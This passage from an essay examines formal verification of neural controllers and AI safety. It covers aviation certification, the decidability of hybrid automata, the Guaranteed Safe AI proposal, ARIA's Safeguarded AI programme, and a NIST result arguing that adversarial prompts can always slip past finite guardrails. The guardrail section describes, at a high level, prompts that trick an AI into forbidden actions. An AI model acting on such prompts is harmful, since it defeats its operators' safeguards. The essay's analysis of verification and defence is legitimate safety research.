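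As of December 2026, no civil aviation authority appears to have approved a neural controller for a safety-critical function. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the Swiss startup Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, a cockpit system that uses a neural network to recognise objects outside. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first EASA approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA presented its work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent results, but no approved product (EASA, 2026).

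The industry standard for ACAS Xu defines its logic with tables, not with the neural networks that researchers verify, so ACAS Xu is not an exception. Cofer classifies it as an application that does not need machine learning.

Cofer nevertheless considers such small networks the most promising candidates for critical functions. He thinks a network with a few well-defined sensor inputs could eventually qualify even for level A, if its data is rigorously controlled and there is a strong case that it has no unintended behaviour. Current verifiers work best on networks of this size. But for now, EASA does not accept networks at level A or B, and the joint standard's committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

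Regulators treat road vehicles differently. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. California issues permits for driverless services and can restrict them, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Neural networks therefore already perform safety-critical tasks on public roads, although no authority has approved the networks themselves in the way DO-178C would require for an aircraft.

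## Where does the comparison between hard and soft computing fail?

Zadeh's distinction between hard and soft computing is a poor guide to what engineers can prove. Verifiers can answer some questions about trained networks, while for some simple conventional machines there are questions that no algorithm can answer in every case. Verification depends more on whether engineers can state precisely what a system must do and describe its environment.

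### A function that nobody can read

Soft computing can be as deterministic as hard computing. Once training has fixed a network's weights, the same input always gives the same output, provided the computer does the arithmetic in the same way. This is true even of transformers, the networks behind large language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a transformer as computing the next token, a word or part of a word, as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding text. A chatbot's replies vary mainly because a separate step picks at random among the likely tokens.

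An explicit rule can also be hard to predict. One example is the rule that replaces x by 4x(1 − x) at every step. Two starting values that differ by a ten-millionth give unrelated results after about 25 steps, because the difference roughly doubles each time. Yet a one-line proof shows that x stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there, because x(1 − x) is then between 0 and 1/4. Zadeh counted chaos theory, the study of such rules, as soft computing, although its equations are explicit.

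A person cannot work out a trained network's behaviour from its structure. Each term of the pendulum controller has an obvious purpose, which helps an engineer to guess an energy function. A trained network's weights rarely give such hints, so the verifier has to work through cases, sometimes billions of them. Such a proof shows that the controller works but not why, and a failed proof gives little idea of which weights to change. Large conventional programs such as the A340's flight control software have a milder form of the same problem, since nobody can keep all of the code in mind.

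In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes one way to recover a readable structure. An automated method studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. The verification language Dafny was enough to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof covers only the program, so an engineer would have to run the program instead of the network or prove that the two always agree. Addition also has a short algorithm, while steering by camera may not have one.

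### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Conventional control systems often switch between modes. In a room with a thermostat, the temperature follows one law when the heating is on and another when it is off. A hybrid automaton models such a system with a finite number of modes, a law of motion for each and rules for switching between them. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, asked when an algorithm can determine whether an automaton will ever reach a given state.

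The longer 1998 version describes a water tank. With the valve in one position, the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second, and in the other it rises by 1 to 3. An algorithm exists for all automata of this kind that meet two conditions. The automaton must never compare variables that follow different laws, and whenever a variable's law changes, the variable must restart from a new value in a specified range. Turning a valve doesn't reset the water level, so an ordinary tank breaks the second condition. One tank is still easy to analyse, but no algorithm works for every automaton that breaks this condition.

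No algorithm can decide reachability for all automata with clocks and even a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause and keep its reading. Henzinger and his co-authors showed that such an automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, which can carry out any computation. The automaton reaches a certain state if and only if the computation stops. An algorithm for reachability would therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

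The imitation needs exact readings. If a reading of 1/2ⁿ seconds stands for the number n, storing the number 50 requires precision finer than a millionth of a billionth of a second. Real clocks are far less precise, so the theorem limits what engineers can decide about their models more than it limits real machines. Engineers can still prove particular automata safe.

Given enough time, a complete verifier can always decide whether a ReLU network meets a linear specification, whereas the verification question for the conventional switching system is undecidable. The network, which is the soft component, loses this advantage when it controls a plant for an unlimited time, because the closed loop can then be as hard to analyse as any hybrid automaton.

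### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish only what a program does as an abstract object. What happens when a physical computer runs the program depends on chips and wiring, which people can learn about only from experience.

Many computer scientists were outraged. Ten of them signed a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objecting that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that Turing and von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct, so the practice was almost as old as the modern computer.

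Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gave a short counterexample to the claim that no proof can ever apply to a physical machine. If a specification is true whatever happens, such as "the heater is on or it is not", logic alone proves that a program running on real hardware meets it. However, such a specification is useless to an engineer.

Fetzer's position was also more moderate than the article's title suggested. In an online discussion, Fetzer insisted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. In another exchange, Fetzer and Martin (1990) largely agreed about what the dispute had been. Fetzer wrote there that a formal assessment might be enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy, where the system also needs testing.

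Fetzer was right about control systems, as the rod with the weak motor shows. But a proof still reduces the testing needed. With the pendulum proof, an engineer mainly has to test its physical premises, such as the strength of the motor, instead of releasing the rod from every angle and at every speed.

### Rough bounds and exact proofs

Zadeh's hard computing aims for precision, certainty and rigour together, but network verifiers often give up precision for certainty and rigour. For example, the rough bounds of ±0.5 for the two-ReLU network would have been enough to verify it if its specification had allowed an error of 0.6 instead of 0.1.

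This is very close to Zadeh's principle of exploiting a tolerance for imprecision to make a problem tractable. It also has the same limit as Zadeh's parking example, because a proof takes a lot of computation when the margin is small, as in the spacecraft docking benchmark.

The definition by Li, Ruan and van der Wal, which Magdalena quotes, would even classify these verifiers as soft computing, because their imprecision is deliberate. Magdalena adds that soft computing uses imprecision only to make the problem solvable, which is also why verifiers use it.

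The difference is that a verifier's imprecision is always on the safe side. Suppose a motor's temperature peaks at 78 °C and must stay below 80 °C. An estimate of 78 °C that may be wrong by 3 degrees either way does not show that the motor is safe. A guaranteed upper bound of 79.5 °C does, even though it is further from the actual peak. With a bound of 81 °C, the verifier would have returned "unknown". This over-approximation fits Zadeh's principle but undermines his contrast between hard and soft computing, because a calculation can be deliberately imprecise and still give a rigorous proof.

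### Precise and imprecise problems

Zadeh's distinction between precise and imprecise problems is a better guide, because only a precise problem gives a verifier something to check.

Stability is a precise problem. Training may find a Lyapunov function by trial and error, which is soft computing, but how the function was found doesn't matter once a verifier has proved that it meets the conditions for stability.

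Suppose a car must "brake comfortably". An engineer might give the verifier something to check by requiring that braking never exceed 2 m/s². A network could satisfy this rule while switching between no braking and 2 m/s² several times a second, which would make passengers sick. The engineer could also limit how quickly the braking changes, but no proof can show that the two rules together capture comfort.

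A deliberately strict rule can sometimes replace a vague one. People disagree about exactly when a slowly moving robot is "too close" to a person, but probably nobody would call five metres too close. A robot that provably stays at least five metres away therefore satisfies every reasonable reading of the phrase, although it will also avoid many harmless movements. This approach doesn't work for "never give harmful advice". Almost any advice could harm someone in some circumstances, so the only rule that covers every reading is to give no advice.

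AI can translate such requirements into logic. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from everyday language often have the wrong meaning, even though they usually follow the rules of the formal language. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend verification from controllers to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the AI meets the specification in the model or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, is a co-author.

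This is closed-loop verification with a much larger plant, which may include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and readably. They suggest that the model allow for a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for each. The VerticalCAS benchmark does the same on a small scale by allowing for different pilot responses.

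The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. The image generator that replaced the camera in the taxiing proofs seems to belong at level 1. Specifications have a separate scale, which ends at level 7 with a complete description of everything people might want. The paper says that "harm" is vague and that a precise definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, so it suggests looking for substitutes that are easier to specify.

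Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have adequate models of the physical world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

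Dickson's more difficult example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson argues that researchers would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict what a new virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but supports using AI to produce verified software.

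A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. In Zadeh's terms, "never make any sequence on this list" is a precise problem, which a program can check, while "never make anything harmful" is an imprecise one. A new pathogen would not be on the list, so the program would miss it.

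Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps still holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in less than two minutes, so long guarantees need extremely reliable models.

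They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is also the control theorists' answer to Zadeh's complaint about "fine print". They argue less convincingly that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Being able to predict something does not necessarily provide a model that a verifier can use. Experienced drivers, for example, anticipate what other drivers will do without being able to write down equations for it.

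In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the criticised proposals with Tegmark, replied that engineers can avoid problems such as undecidability by designing systems that can be verified, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. He added that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another participant answered that without experiments to suggest suitable approximations, nobody could use those laws to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

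Another objection was that a program proven to do what engineers want might also send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to include every system the program could affect. Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys. Dickson also supports verifying code, so their main disagreement is about guarantees for physical outcomes.

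### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as balancing an electricity grid.

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained why the agency had cancelled a planned team for machine learning research. General AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the abilities it needed anyway. The agency moved the £18 million reserved for that research into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later made cybersecurity the priority and dropped the second phase of its physical applications, though the first-phase projects could finish. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora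 Ammann took over as director. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed cybersecurity funding as open.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to rapid AI progress and poorer prospects for an international agreement. The plan still includes physical systems as a later aim, before the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has therefore not conceded Dickson's argument, but it has moved to an area where Dickson's objections are weakest, because a secure program can have a precise specification and its surroundings are mostly other software.

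### Proofs written by AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought only superintelligence would make a major difference to the approach as a whole. AI has since made proofs much cheaper. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with a team of AI agents took five weeks to build and verify a complete system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The person was a specialist in formal methods, so others might need longer. Even so, cost now looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did when Airbus engineers found no affordable way to prove a whole avionics program correct.

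If a small trusted program can check a proof, it does not matter whether an AI wrote it. In the words of ARIA's funding call, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The call supports Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. One of Keystone's goals is to prove that the fast software that runs a transformer computes exactly the function defined by the transformer's weights. This specification is precise, but meeting it does not guarantee that the transformer's answers are true or harmless.

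Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to choose the specification and make sure the model is accurate. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specification and the model as AI does more of the proving. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) also notes that a proof depends on its assumptions and on how well the formal model matches the deployed system. An AI can prove that a car will stop in time if its brakes deliver 6 m/s², but someone still has to test whether they do.

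### NIST's theorem about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt, which is a text that tricks the AI into doing something its operator has forbidden. The proof builds on the work of Kurt Gödel and Gregory Chaitin. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it in June 2026.

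Chaitin's argument concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits. Suppose a reliable checker could prove, for some text, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. A program much shorter than a million bits could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the text. That program's existence would contradict the proof, so the checker can never prove this about any text, although it is true of infinitely many.

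Vassilev applies this argument to forbidden prompts. For any checker, there are forbidden prompts for which it cannot prove that the shortest program that prints them is longer than a certain length. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any guardrails, but this does not seem to follow. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that prints it. For example, nothing would get past a guardrail that blocked every prompt, though it would be useless. NIST's advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. This is sensible even without the theorem, because attackers keep finding new prompts.

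The theorem does not limit the verification of fixed controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks. Their inputs are a few numbers, the specification is a formula, and a complete verifier can decide whether any input in a given region violates the specification. The theorem is more relevant to robots that follow written instructions, though a safeguard that checks only distances does not have to interpret those instructions.

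*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a broader claim about systems that learn without limit and modify themselves. One of its arguments uses Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A fixed network is much simpler than an arbitrary program because it always finishes after the same number of operations.

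Learning alone does not make a proof impossible either, since the stability proof for Lewis's robot arms covered networks that were still learning.
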